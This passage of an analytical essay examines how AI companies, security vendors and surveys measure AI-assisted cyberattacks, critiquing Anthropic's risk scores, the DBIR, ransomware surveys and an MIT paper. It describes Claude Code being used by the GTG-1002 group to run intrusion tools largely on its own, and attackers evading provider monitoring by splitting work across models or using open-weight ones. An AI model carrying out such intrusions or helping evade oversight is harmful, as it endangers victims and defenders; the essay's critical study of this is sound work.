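Detection may also affect the scores. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals that Anthropic used to rate actors, and Guru and colleagues write that the score draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests. A classifier that detects more of an account's activity could therefore raise the account's score even if its behaviour stayed the same. Scores could also rise if Claude became more useful to attackers during the year, because the model could then contribute more in response to the same request. That would be a real increase in danger, though the attackers' aims would not have changed.

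The techniques changed much less than the ratings. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques and their frequency stayed about the same. They attribute the higher scores to a shift towards work inside compromised networks. Lateral movement is too rare to explain the full 22.6-point rise. Even if all 54 accounts that used it came from the second half, they would make up only 13% of that half's 416 accounts.

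Among other techniques, account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary, cites both changes as evidence that attackers are using AI deeper into their operations. Neither text specifies whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If occurrences of account discovery rose by 8.9% in relative terms, the share of studied accounts using it could still have fallen, provided the number of those accounts grew by more than 8.9%. The shift is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence of its size.

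### Nearly the same accounts in the DBIR

Verizon's report on the 793 actors is much less alarming. The DBIR's AI section puts less than 1% of them, at most seven actors, in the high or critical tiers and the rest in medium and low. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a practitioner's commentary, highlights the figure of less than 1% (Munera, 2026).

This is compatible with Anthropic's 56% if nearly all of the riskier accounts were rated medium. More than half of recent attackers count as dangerous if the threshold is medium, and that share has risen by two thirds in under a year, but almost none do if the threshold is high.

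A cut-off can also make a modest change look dramatic. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, a rise from 33.5% to 56.1% above a fixed line means the average rose by 0.58 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 points (again invented), the average score would have risen by about 6 points on a scale of 100.

The higher cut-off leaves too few cases to measure a trend. If there were two high-risk actors in the first half and five in the second, that would be a 2.5-fold increase. But if each of the seven were equally likely to fall in either half, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 45% of the time. Publishing the full distribution of scores for each half would let readers check whether the trend holds at other cut-offs.

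The two publications may also not use the same scale. Verizon lists the platform an actor used, such as a chat window or a coding tool, among the signals for the rating. Guru and colleagues don't list it among the parts of their score, and find that users of the different platforms have statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Anthropic may have revised its method between the two analyses. If so, combining the 1% and the 56% would be a mistake.

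Verizon examined whether AI was helping attackers do anything unusual. For each ATT&CK technique in Anthropic's data, it looked up how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect, and that defences don't need reinventing.

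Sampling bias is unlikely to overturn the finding that familiar techniques dominate. Even if observations of rare techniques were only a quarter as likely as others to enter the data, their true share would be about 9%. The scheme used to classify techniques is a bigger limitation. Verizon points out that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, so an entirely new kind of attack would either be missing from the data or be classified as a familiar technique. Attackers can also use a known technique in unfamiliar code. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malware in which a language model had written large amounts of harmless filler to disguise the harmful part. Users of nearly two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's data wanted help with hiding code, so defenders may know a technique well and still miss the program that uses it.

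The DBIR also compares what attackers ask an AI for with what happens to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities 32%. In Verizon's breach data, however, phishing's share of entry points has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations it covers, though it may help more with fraud against individuals, which the DBIR leaves out. The number of successful phishing attacks could still have grown if other kinds of breach grew just as fast. Even so, a count of requests to Claude is a poor guide to which attacks succeed.

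Munera advises companies to stop treating AI as a separate category in their risk registers and to map AI-assisted attacks to the techniques they already track. The rarity figures support this advice reasonably well, but the 1% figure adds little, because a rating of how concerning an account looks doesn't measure how many companies it harmed.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The case at the top of Anthropic's scale is an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic reports that the group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the model could run them and choose its next step from the results. Claude explored networks, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and collected data, and people intervened only at a few key moments. Guru and colleagues write that the group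 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

They use the case to argue that counting techniques misses what matters. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, which was comparable to dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. The group stood out because of the software it built around Claude to link the stages of an attack. A table of techniques would omit that software and make the campaign look ordinary.

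GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but this is weak evidence that the score works, because Anthropic published the scoring method seven months after the campaign, when it already regarded the case as its most serious. A better test would score new accounts early and check later which ones were used to break into systems.

Anthropic holds most of the evidence for the campaign. To check its account, another company would need technical indicators to search for in its own records. Anthropic says it shares such indicators with partners in government and industry. Organizations without them can't use the ATT&CK numbers in the June study instead, because the number for logging in to another machine remotely, for example, fits many unrelated intrusions. Confirmation from victims and a count of them would also help. Anthropic's shorter summary describes Claude "attempting to infiltrate targets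 around the world", and the longer study reports successful compromises, but neither gives the number of attempts or successes.

Verizon's DBIR calls Anthropic's report of the campaign a watershed moment for many practitioners, including its own authors. This shows how influential the case was, but the DBIR doesn't present separate evidence that the campaign happened as described. More reports citing Anthropic would not add independent evidence either.

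Two organisations could examine PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Google's Gemini model to operate a victim's phone, and compare their results. The security company ESET found it first. Google's analysts then examined the program themselves and found uses of the AI that the initial public reports had not covered. Nobody outside Anthropic can check Claude's logs in this way unless Anthropic shares them.

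Later cases make it more likely that an AI agent could have done the kind of work Anthropic describes in the GTG-1002 case. CyberInsider's account of Google's September 2026 report describes a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems and used AI agents to scan for weaknesses and harvest credentials. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours and compromised thousands of third-party credentials. This case can't confirm who GTG-1002 was, how many targets it breached or how much of the work Claude did alone.

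### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft count

OpenAI organises its reports around operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, February 2026) presents case studies of actors who combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were involved in covert influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers an October report on two more campaigns.

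The difference between OpenAI's two clusters and Anthropic's 832 accounts mostly reflects what each company chose to write about. OpenAI's June and October reports concern propaganda, while Anthropic's study concerns hacking. A cluster can also contain any number of accounts, so the two counts don't show that attackers prefer Claude.

Google has a wider range of evidence. Its Threat Intelligence Group combines activity on Gemini with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and its own research, so it can find attacks that used another company's model. In the May edition, it reports the first case it had seen of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believes was developed with the help of AI. Google doesn't think the attacker used Gemini, so it would have missed this case if it had looked only at Gemini's logs. It inferred the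 use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This method can miss cases too, because an attacker who tidied up the code would have removed most of these clues.

The May edition also shows how much a count of misuse depends on the unit. One state-linked group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A chart could accurately count this as one group, as thousands of prompts, or by the number of accounts used, which is unknown.

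Google's most recent edition, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of November 16, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) covers it under a heading about the growing number of documented AI cyberattacks. Under that heading, it reports that more than 20 zero-day vulnerabilities were exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks used AI, because attackers may have found the vulnerabilities with or without it. It also compares a single month with an average. The increase is still large enough to matter to anyone responsible for patching software.

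Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, states that the company processes more than 165 trillion security signals and screens 5.2 billion emails a day. These figures show how much Microsoft can observe. But a signal may be an ordinary event, so the total doesn't measure how often attacks occur, with or without AI.

The companies also describe different attacks when they report how independent AI attackers have become, so their statements can all be true even though they seem to conflict. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* stated that a human is typically still involved and that autonomous AI isn't running the campaigns. Five months earlier, Anthropic had described a single campaign that was largely autonomous. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google had still not seen attackers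 use a fully autonomous system for one demanding type of attack, finding and exploiting zero-day flaws in real targets. None of the three companies' statements gives the share of attacks in which an AI worked mostly alone.

That share will be hard to define if AI becomes a routine tool. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, telling reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". The assumption is sensible for a defender, but Hultquist did not present it as a measurement. If it is correct, a complete count of attacks by AI users would include every attack. A vendor's count could then keep rising only because the vendor got better at recognizing AI use, as in the CrowdStrike example. For the counts to be informative, reports would have to distinguish what the AI did, such as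 polishing an email or choosing the next target.

### Attackers outside the logs

An AI company can observe misuse only on its own systems. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so an attacker can use one on a private computer. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that provider logs miss this activity completely.

Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and its February 2026 report both describe actors who appeared to do this. If an attacker uses 15 techniques and takes five to each of three companies, no company sees the whole attack, and each may see only a few requests that look harmless on their own. If all three ban the attacker, adding up their reports would count one person three times. Splitting the work can therefore make the reported number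 of attackers too low or too high, and make each attacker look less capable.

The reports also omit accounts that the company fails to detect, which may differ from the ones it catches. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk actors often look ordinary in the type and number of techniques they use, which suggests that detectors tuned to those features would miss them. If high-risk accounts were one-tenth as likely as others to enter Anthropic's data, a reported share of seven in 793 would correspond to a true share of about 8%. The reported share could also be too high, since investigators put more effort into cases that look serious. Without an independent sample of accounts, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

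*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that these gaps will grow. Attackers have reason to leave hosted models if open-weight models give similar results for the money, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. An attacker can make up for a less capable open-weight model by running it for longer or building better software around it. The essay cites the strict safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as an example of the pressure to leave hosted models. Better safeguards could therefore reduce both the harm done with hosted models and the evidence available about attackers.

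Many attackers apparently still wanted hosted models in early 2026. In the February edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported that an underground service advertised as having its own AI actually relied on commercial models. The May edition describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models. Such middlemen may send many customers' requests through a single account. The AI company can still read the requests, but it may not be able to tell how many attackers are behind them.

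Some evidence comes from attackers' own machines and doesn't depend on an AI company. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* mentions two cases. Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions given to Claude Code, and Check Point Research watched the infrastructure behind the VoidLink malware and reconstructed how its developer had used AI. Such evidence can reveal the use of any model, including one that runs privately. But getting it usually requires a mistake by the attacker, and AI may help attackers make fewer mistakes.

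If attackers do move away from hosted models, the number of banned accounts could fall while attacks increase. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use AI, 80% of them use hosted models, and the companies detect and ban 10% of those, or 80 attackers. If the number of attackers later doubles but only 30% still use hosted models, the same detection rate will produce 60 bans, a 25% decline. If the most capable attackers left first, the average risk score of the remaining accounts would probably fall too.

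## Surveys and headline percentages about AI-driven attacks

When attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, AI companies' logs contain no record of the attack. Several security vendors survey victims about the part AI played, and these surveys can in principle cover attacks made with any model. But respondents rarely know which tools the attacker used, and headlines often change the meaning of their answers.

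### The 84% in Semperis' survey

Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products, writes on the web page for its 2026 *Ransomware Risk Report* that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". The CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* also refers to attacks, but the article's first sentence gives the figure as 84% of surveyed victims. That sentence is closer to what Semperis measured, because the company surveyed people at victim organisations and didn't sample attacks.

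The share of victims who faced an attack involving AI can differ from the share of attacks that involved AI, because 69% of respondents reported several ransomware attacks within a year. Suppose that 69 of 100 victims suffered three attacks each (three is an assumed figure) and the other 31 suffered one each, for a total of 238 attacks. If 84 of the victims faced AI at least once, between 35% and 93% of the attacks could have involved it.

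According to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026), the research company Censuswide surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries in the first half of 2026. The survey included only organisations where ransomware had disrupted business, so the results can't show how likely an attack is. Semperis' web page doesn't include the wording of the question about AI or how Censuswide found its respondents.

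The 84% equals the sum of the 40% of respondents who reported an AI-based attack and the 44% who reported that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. Adding them is correct only if nobody reported both. If the two experiences were independent, 17.6% of respondents would have had both, and the combined figure would be 66.4%. The questionnaire may have allowed only one answer, which would rule out overlap. But THE Journal charts both figures with the results for defensive AI, which 49% of respondents had used successfully and which had failed for 23%. The four figures add up to 156%, so if they came from one question, respondents could choose several answers, and it would be strange if nobody had chosen both of the first two.

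The total also mixes the two families of control. The 40% is about attackers who use AI, while the 44% is about attacks on AI systems, the kind the refund company wants to know about.

A victim can sometimes establish that attackers exploited its AI agent, because a log of the agent's actions may contain the attackers' instructions. It is much harder to tell whether the attackers used AI themselves. After a ransomware attack, the victim has emails, malicious files, login records and a ransom note. Either a language model or a person could have written a fluent email. Code occasionally contains clues, as did the exploit that Google's analysts examined, but firm proof tends to come from the attacker's own machines, which few of the 1,200 respondents can have searched.

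### What happens when respondents guess

Let p be the true share of victims whose attackers used AI. Sensitivity is the share of those victims who say yes when a survey asks about it, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other victims who also say yes. Then

reported share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Suppose 20% of victims faced an attacker who used AI, and 95% of those victims say so in a survey. Suppose also that 80% of the other victims say the same, because they assume any convincing attack must involve AI. The survey result will be 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 83%, and about three quarters of the yes answers will be wrong.

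To recover the true share, a reader can turn the formula around:

p = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With a reported share of 84% and a sensitivity of 95%, the answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 83% | 8% |

The 84% figure is about right if respondents rarely guess wrong. But if they mostly say yes whether or not it is true, raising the false-positive rate by three points can lower the estimate from 27% to 8%.

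Sampling error grows in the same way. For 1,200 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error around 84% is about 2.1 points. Solving the formula for p divides that margin by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. With rates of 95% and 80%, the margin becomes 2.1 / 0.15 = 14 points, so the estimate of 27% has a range of 13% to 41%. If both groups of victims are equally likely to say yes, the difference is zero and the survey provides no information about p.

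A survey company could measure the false-positive rate by showing respondents evidence from ransomware cases in 2018, when criminals had no capable language models, and asking whether the attackers had used one. Every yes would be a false positive. If 60% of respondents said yes about these cases, and the same share said yes about recent cases without AI, the estimate of p would be 0.24 / 0.35, or 69%. The company would still have to guess the sensitivity, but the guess would affect the estimate less.

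### What other vendors asked

Three more vendors published ransomware surveys in 2026. Proofpoint, which sells email security, produced the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), and Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, produced *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026). Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is the seventh in an annual series. *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site クラウド Watch, gives the size of Proofpoint's sample.

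| Survey | Respondents | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 1,200 people at organisations that ransomware had disrupted | Victims who reported that attackers exploited AI in some way | 84% |
| Proofpoint | 953 security staff in 12 countries | Ransomware victims who said AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
| Halcyon | 100 security leaders in the United States | Leaders who think AI has made ransomware attacks more effective | 78% |
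| Sophos | 5,000 organisations in 17 countries, including 2,158 victims | No figure for attackers' use of AI among the key findings | – |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Proofpoint's respondents had to judge whether the attackers used AI and whether the attack would have been less effective without it. Proofpoint writes that victims "confirmed" this. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, more cautiously writes that they "said" it, but also quotes Proofpoint's conclusion that "evidence of AI involvement was the norm, not the exception". A victim's opinion about an attack is weak evidence of how the attacker prepared it. Proofpoint also found that 40% of respondents blamed a lure that looked legitimate. AI may well have made those lures convincing, but a convincing lure could also lead victims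 to assume that attackers used AI when they didn't.

Proofpoint's figures for how attacks began have a similar problem. According to the company's web page, 47% of incidents started with a malicious link. In Palmer's account, 47% of incidents involved such a link at some point, 46% involved a malicious attachment and 36% involved the theft of login details. These shares add up to 129%, so they can't all describe the single step that started each attack.

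Security leaders could answer Halcyon's question without having experienced an attack, so its 78% measures what they believe about ransomware in general. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points even if the sample was random. Only 6% thought AI had improved their own defences, and Halcyon divides 78 by 6 to give attackers a "13:1 advantage". But this ratio compares the sizes of two groups of respondents, so it would be the same whether the 78% thought AI helped attackers a little or enormously.

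Halcyon's report also gives two meanings for its 49% figure. In a summary graphic, it is the share of respondents that "fell victim to attack", while in the text it is the share of victims that detected their last attack too late. If both were true, only about 24 of the 100 respondents would have detected an attack too late.

Sophos makes its results easier to check by printing the question and the number of answers under its charts, and by asking mostly about things a victim can know, such as whether the criminals encrypted any data and how much money they demanded. Because Sophos asked all 5,000 organisations whether ransomware had hit them in the past year, it can also report the share that said yes, which was about 43%. In CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* of 1,100 security leaders, the share was 78%. Chance can't explain a 35-point gap between samples of this size, so the surveys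 must differ in whom they reached, what counted as a hit, or both. Official surveys that draw random samples avoid part of this problem.

The surveys disagree even about ransom payments, which a company should find easier to establish than an attacker's use of AI. Semperis reports that 59% of organisations paid, Proofpoint 54% and Sophos 48%. The Sophos figure covers only the 56% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted. Those payers are about 27% of all victims in its survey, close to the 31% in Verizon's data and less than half of Semperis' figure.

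Semperis also presents its 59% as continuing a decline from 78% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. But the 59% comes only from organisations whose business an attack had disrupted, while Semperis (2025) described a study of nearly 1,500 organisations without that requirement. The three figures therefore don't cover the same population. Disrupted companies probably have more reason to pay, so the true decline may be larger than the reported one.

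Percentages from victims alone are also weak evidence of whether a control works. Sophos found that 97% of victims of attacks that began with compromised credentials had multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, in at least some form. Sophos correctly concludes that this control isn't enough on its own, but the figure doesn't show that the control is useless. If 99.5% of comparable companies without such an attack also had it (an invented figure), the odds of having it would be 199 to 1 among them and only about 32 to 1 among the victims, which would be consistent with a strong protective effect. Sophos could ask the 2,842 respondents that ransomware hadn't hit whether they had multi-factor authentication.

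### Rare events and national totals

False positives distort a survey's result most when the event is rare. Suppose that 1% of companies have had an AI agent hijacked and all of them answer correctly. If 2% of the other companies wrongly report a hijacking, the survey's result will be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, three times the true rate. By contrast, if 2% of the real victims wrongly said no, the result would fall by only 0.02 percentage points, because there are so few victims.

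Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that estimates of financial losses from cybercrime depend on a few extreme answers. The title refers to sex surveys with the same problem. Men report far more female partners than women report male partners, although the totals should match in a population with equal numbers of men and women. A few respondents who give very high numbers account for much of the gap.

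To estimate a national loss, a survey company typically multiplies the average loss per respondent by the population:

national loss = (population / respondents) × sum of reported losses.

When a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate losses among 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. In Florêncio and Herley's example, one respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. If that person had really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the mistake would inflate the estimate by $9 billion.

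Other respondents' mistakes are unlikely to cancel out an overstated loss. Nobody can report a negative loss, so a person who lost $5,000 can understate it by at most $5,000 but overstate it by any amount. Even honest answers produce unstable totals, because a few victims suffer most of the losses and a sample of 1,000 may include none of them or too many. Random sampling doesn't solve this, but using a much larger sample and checking the largest claims against bank records both help.

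The largest answers can pull a survey's mean far above its median. In Sophos' figures on ransom demands, the mean was $3.1 million and the median $698,000, even after Sophos had removed demands of $40 million or more. The median is more useful to a company that wants to know what a typical attacker would ask for. An insurer that has to cover every claim needs the mean with extreme cases included, which a survey estimates poorly.

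### The paper that put AI behind 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI had driven 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The figure, which did not come from a survey, is one of the most widely criticised percentages about AI and ransomware. Siegel and Zeijlemaker were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for assessing cyber risk.

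The team classified attackers instead of attacks. It identified ransomware groups that it considered AI users and counted every recorded incident by those groups, which came to 2,272 of 2,811 incidents, or 80.83%. If the groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the same data would have contained about 227 attacks with AI, or 8% of all incidents.

The total of 2,811 also appears to cover only ten groups. A later table in the paper lists yearly incidents for the "top 10 AI-associated" ransomware groups, and the 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811. Two of these groups, Play and Medusa, aren't in the paper's list of attackers that use AI. Subtracting their 539 incidents leaves exactly 2,272, or 80.83% of the total. The percentage is therefore the share of eight groups in the combined 2024 incidents of ten. Including all other ransomware groups would have lowered it, unless most of them also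 used AI. By the table's title, however, all ten groups were associated with AI, so the percentage should have been 100%.

The evidence that these groups used AI was also thin. Siegel and colleagues cite LockBit's habit of starting encryption at night, on weekends or on holidays as an example of AI making decisions autonomously, but a person or a simple timer could do the same. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

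The claim became stronger as it spread. The paper described incidents "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but Sivesind (2025) wrote in September, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". That wording leaves out the inference that attackers who use AI used it in these attacks, which was the weakest part of the method.

Security researchers objected in late October. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and denied its claim that the group REvil used AI to set ransom demands. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that the paper didn't define an AI-enabled attack. The paper cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that didn't mention AI. It also listed the malware Emotet, which Gooding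 notes had been dismantled years earlier. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, also ridiculed the method.

MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel promised a new version, which Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also mentions, and told reporters that the paper's main points were that ransomware groups' use of AI was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. This summary is far more modest than the original claim. Use of AI may well be increasing, but the paper's count couldn't show that because it gave the groups the same labels in every year.

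The paper was wrong to treat its labels as evidence of AI use, but its critics' observations don't establish the true percentage either. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other investigators agreed in replies to his post. Their experience makes it unlikely that AI was running whole ransomware attacks on a large scale in 2025. But people who reply to a post are a convenience sample too, and investigators who examine a victim's computers would usually not detect that an attacker had used a chatbot to write an email.

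### How percentages change as others repeat them

CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose by 89% shares a weakness with the MIT paper, because its wording also applies the AI label to the attacker rather than the attack. Suppose a vendor tracks 17 equally active groups and knows that nine use AI. If its analysts learn a year later that the other eight do too, they will count every attack by those eight, and the total will rise by 89% even if the eight had used AI all along.

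Readers can't interpret the 89% without knowing what makes an adversary AI-enabled, whether CrowdStrike also applied that label to the earlier year's attacks, and how many attacks it counted that year. A rise from 100 to 189 attacks and a rise from 10,000 to 18,900 are both 89% increases, but a security team would respond to them very differently. In the headline of its February 2026 story on CrowdStrike's warning, "AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year", Infosecurity Magazine described attacks by groups that use AI somewhere in their work as AI-powered attacks.

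The DBIR's 31% for breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability, with or without AI, changed even more. Hackread, a security news site, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, turned it into AI helping in 31% of breaches. To get from one statement to the other, they would have needed to know how often AI helped in each kind of breach:

share of breaches with AI = 0.31 × a + 0.69 × b,

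where a is the share of vulnerability breaches in which AI helped and b is the share of all other breaches in which it did. If AI helped in 20% of the first kind and 5% of the others, the answer would be about 10%. If it helped in 60% and 40%, the answer would be 46%. The 31% is compatible with any result from zero to 100%. A reader who saw the claim at Hackread and checked it at ThaiCERT would find the same number in both places and might take that as confirmation.

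## Commercial incentives and the choice of what to publish

Careless repetition may explain how the DBIR's 31% became a figure about AI. Companies that publish threat reports also have a financial interest in what readers conclude, and this influences which cases they describe.

### Who gains from which finding

A company that sells a defence benefits when readers believe that the attack it stops is common and serious. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) finds that vendor-sponsored work dominates the research on whether threat intelligence pays for itself. Sponsors may choose measures that favour their products, though this doesn't necessarily make their data wrong.

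Customers can hardly measure how well a security company protects them, so incident responders gain from showing their skill in detailed accounts of dramatic break-ins. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) quotes a researcher at the security vendor Kaspersky who described the purpose of public reports as a "PR-coup" that attracts customers for the private ones. Unlike an ingenious attack on a famous victim, a break-in with a guessed password doesn't serve that purpose, even if it is a hundred times as common.

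AI companies' incentives are more mixed. A misuse report makes the company look vigilant, and if the model did much of the attacker's work, the report also advertises what the model can do. But the same facts may convince customers or regulators that the model is unsafe. An AI company has the least reason to publish cases where it noticed the abuse too late or failed to stop it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an assessment of what AI companies disclose, found that they reveal less about risks than about capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work.

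AI companies have also begun to sell defences. *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (Goldman, 2026) describes the February launch of Claude Code Security, Anthropic's first product for security teams. According to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, shares in the software security company JFrog fell nearly 25% that day, and CrowdStrike's fell about 11% on the next trading day. Anthropic now has a product to sell to readers who worry about AI-assisted attacks, while older vendors have more reason to argue that a general-purpose model can't replace their products. The research and advisory firm Forrester identifies a further conflict in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, because AI companies can now charge for finding flaws that their own coding assistants may have written.

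### Inflated threats and selected cases

Commercial incentives can lead a publisher to exaggerate a threat, or to describe some real threats accurately and leave others out.

In August 2025, the security vendor ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, which was an exaggeration, though probably an honest one. The program existed, but Sophos notes that it was most likely an academic proof of concept, not criminal malware. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, a fairly sceptical article, repeated ESET's claim without the correction. Vendors get attention for announcing a "first", which gives them a reason to publish before checking further.

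A security researcher who blogs as ramimac lists common faults in vendors' research, including sensational statistics, old techniques presented as new, and speculation stated as fact. The researcher thinks a week of reading would be enough to find an example of each. Readers with the right expertise can often spot such faults by examining the claim itself.

Readers cannot detect selective publication by checking the published reports for errors. Suppose a vendor investigates 100 break-ins, 90 with stolen passwords and 10 with a new exploit, and publishes reports on five of each. Even if all ten reports are accurate, half of them involve the new exploit, which attackers used in only a tenth of the break-ins.

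### What 629 commercial reports left out

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay looked for this kind of selection across the industry. They collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centres. The best known of these centres is Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which Deibert directs. From published statements, earlier research and an interview with one vendor's researcher, they concluded that vendors prefer cases with an unusual technique, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker. Attacks on civil society, such as activist groups and journalists, tend to lack at least two of these features. The attackers can often use cheap methods, and the victims can't afford premium security products.

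The team coded each report for how much attention it gave to civil society, where the victims were and which government it blamed. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Such threats were the main subject of 22 reports (about 4% of the total), a secondary subject of 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

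The two groups of reports also differed in which governments they blamed. Commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a state in 40 cases, and named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of them. Independent reports named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases and other governments, such as Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, in the other 11. In Africa, the commercial reports covered three operations against civil society, all in Egypt, while the independent reports covered twelve in five countries.

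These counts would show that vendors underreport attacks on civil society only if the true share of such attacks were known to be above 13%, and nobody knows the true share. The independent reports can't be used to estimate it, because the researchers chose to study civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their count could have refuted their theory but can't rule out others. The most obvious alternative is that vendors rarely see attacks on organisations that don't buy their products. In the filter formula, a low chance that a vendor sees an attack produces the same small share as a low chance that it publishes one.

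Three case studies help separate these explanations. The first concerns APT28, a group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence that APT28 stole a journalist's emails and leaked them with false material inserted. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two made it a priority. Yet civil society made up 21% of the targets in a related phishing campaign that Citizen Lab examined, and 36% in another that the vendor SecureWorks examined.

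How strongly these omissions suggest selection depends on how many victims each report describes. If 21% of APT28's targets belonged to civil society and each report described one target at random, 79% of the reports would omit civil society, slightly more than the 74% that did. If each report described ten random targets, only about 9% would omit it (0.79¹⁰). Maschmeyer and colleagues don't give the number of victims per report, but they quote a summary by the vendor Symantec that lists five kinds of APT28 target from 2017 and 2018 without mentioning civil society. Selection is a good explanation for the omission in broad summaries like that one.

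The second case was a phishing operation against Tibetan activists that cost the attacker an estimated $1,000. No vendor reported on it, even after Citizen Lab did. Six months later, the vendor Recorded Future described a campaign by the same attacker, who had adopted more sophisticated methods by then. This is consistent with vendors preferring to report on sophisticated attacks, but Recorded Future may not have seen the earlier operation.

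The third case gives the best evidence that vendors omitted something they could see. Five commercial reports covered Tropic Trooper, a group that also attacked Tibetan activists, and none mentioned civil society. But PwC's report cited Citizen Lab's research on the group, and Trend Micro's listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical traces without discussing what it implied. A citation and a domain name are weak evidence, and Trend Micro's analysts may have overlooked the domain's significance. Maschmeyer and colleagues describe the industry's failures as ones of "omission rather than commission".

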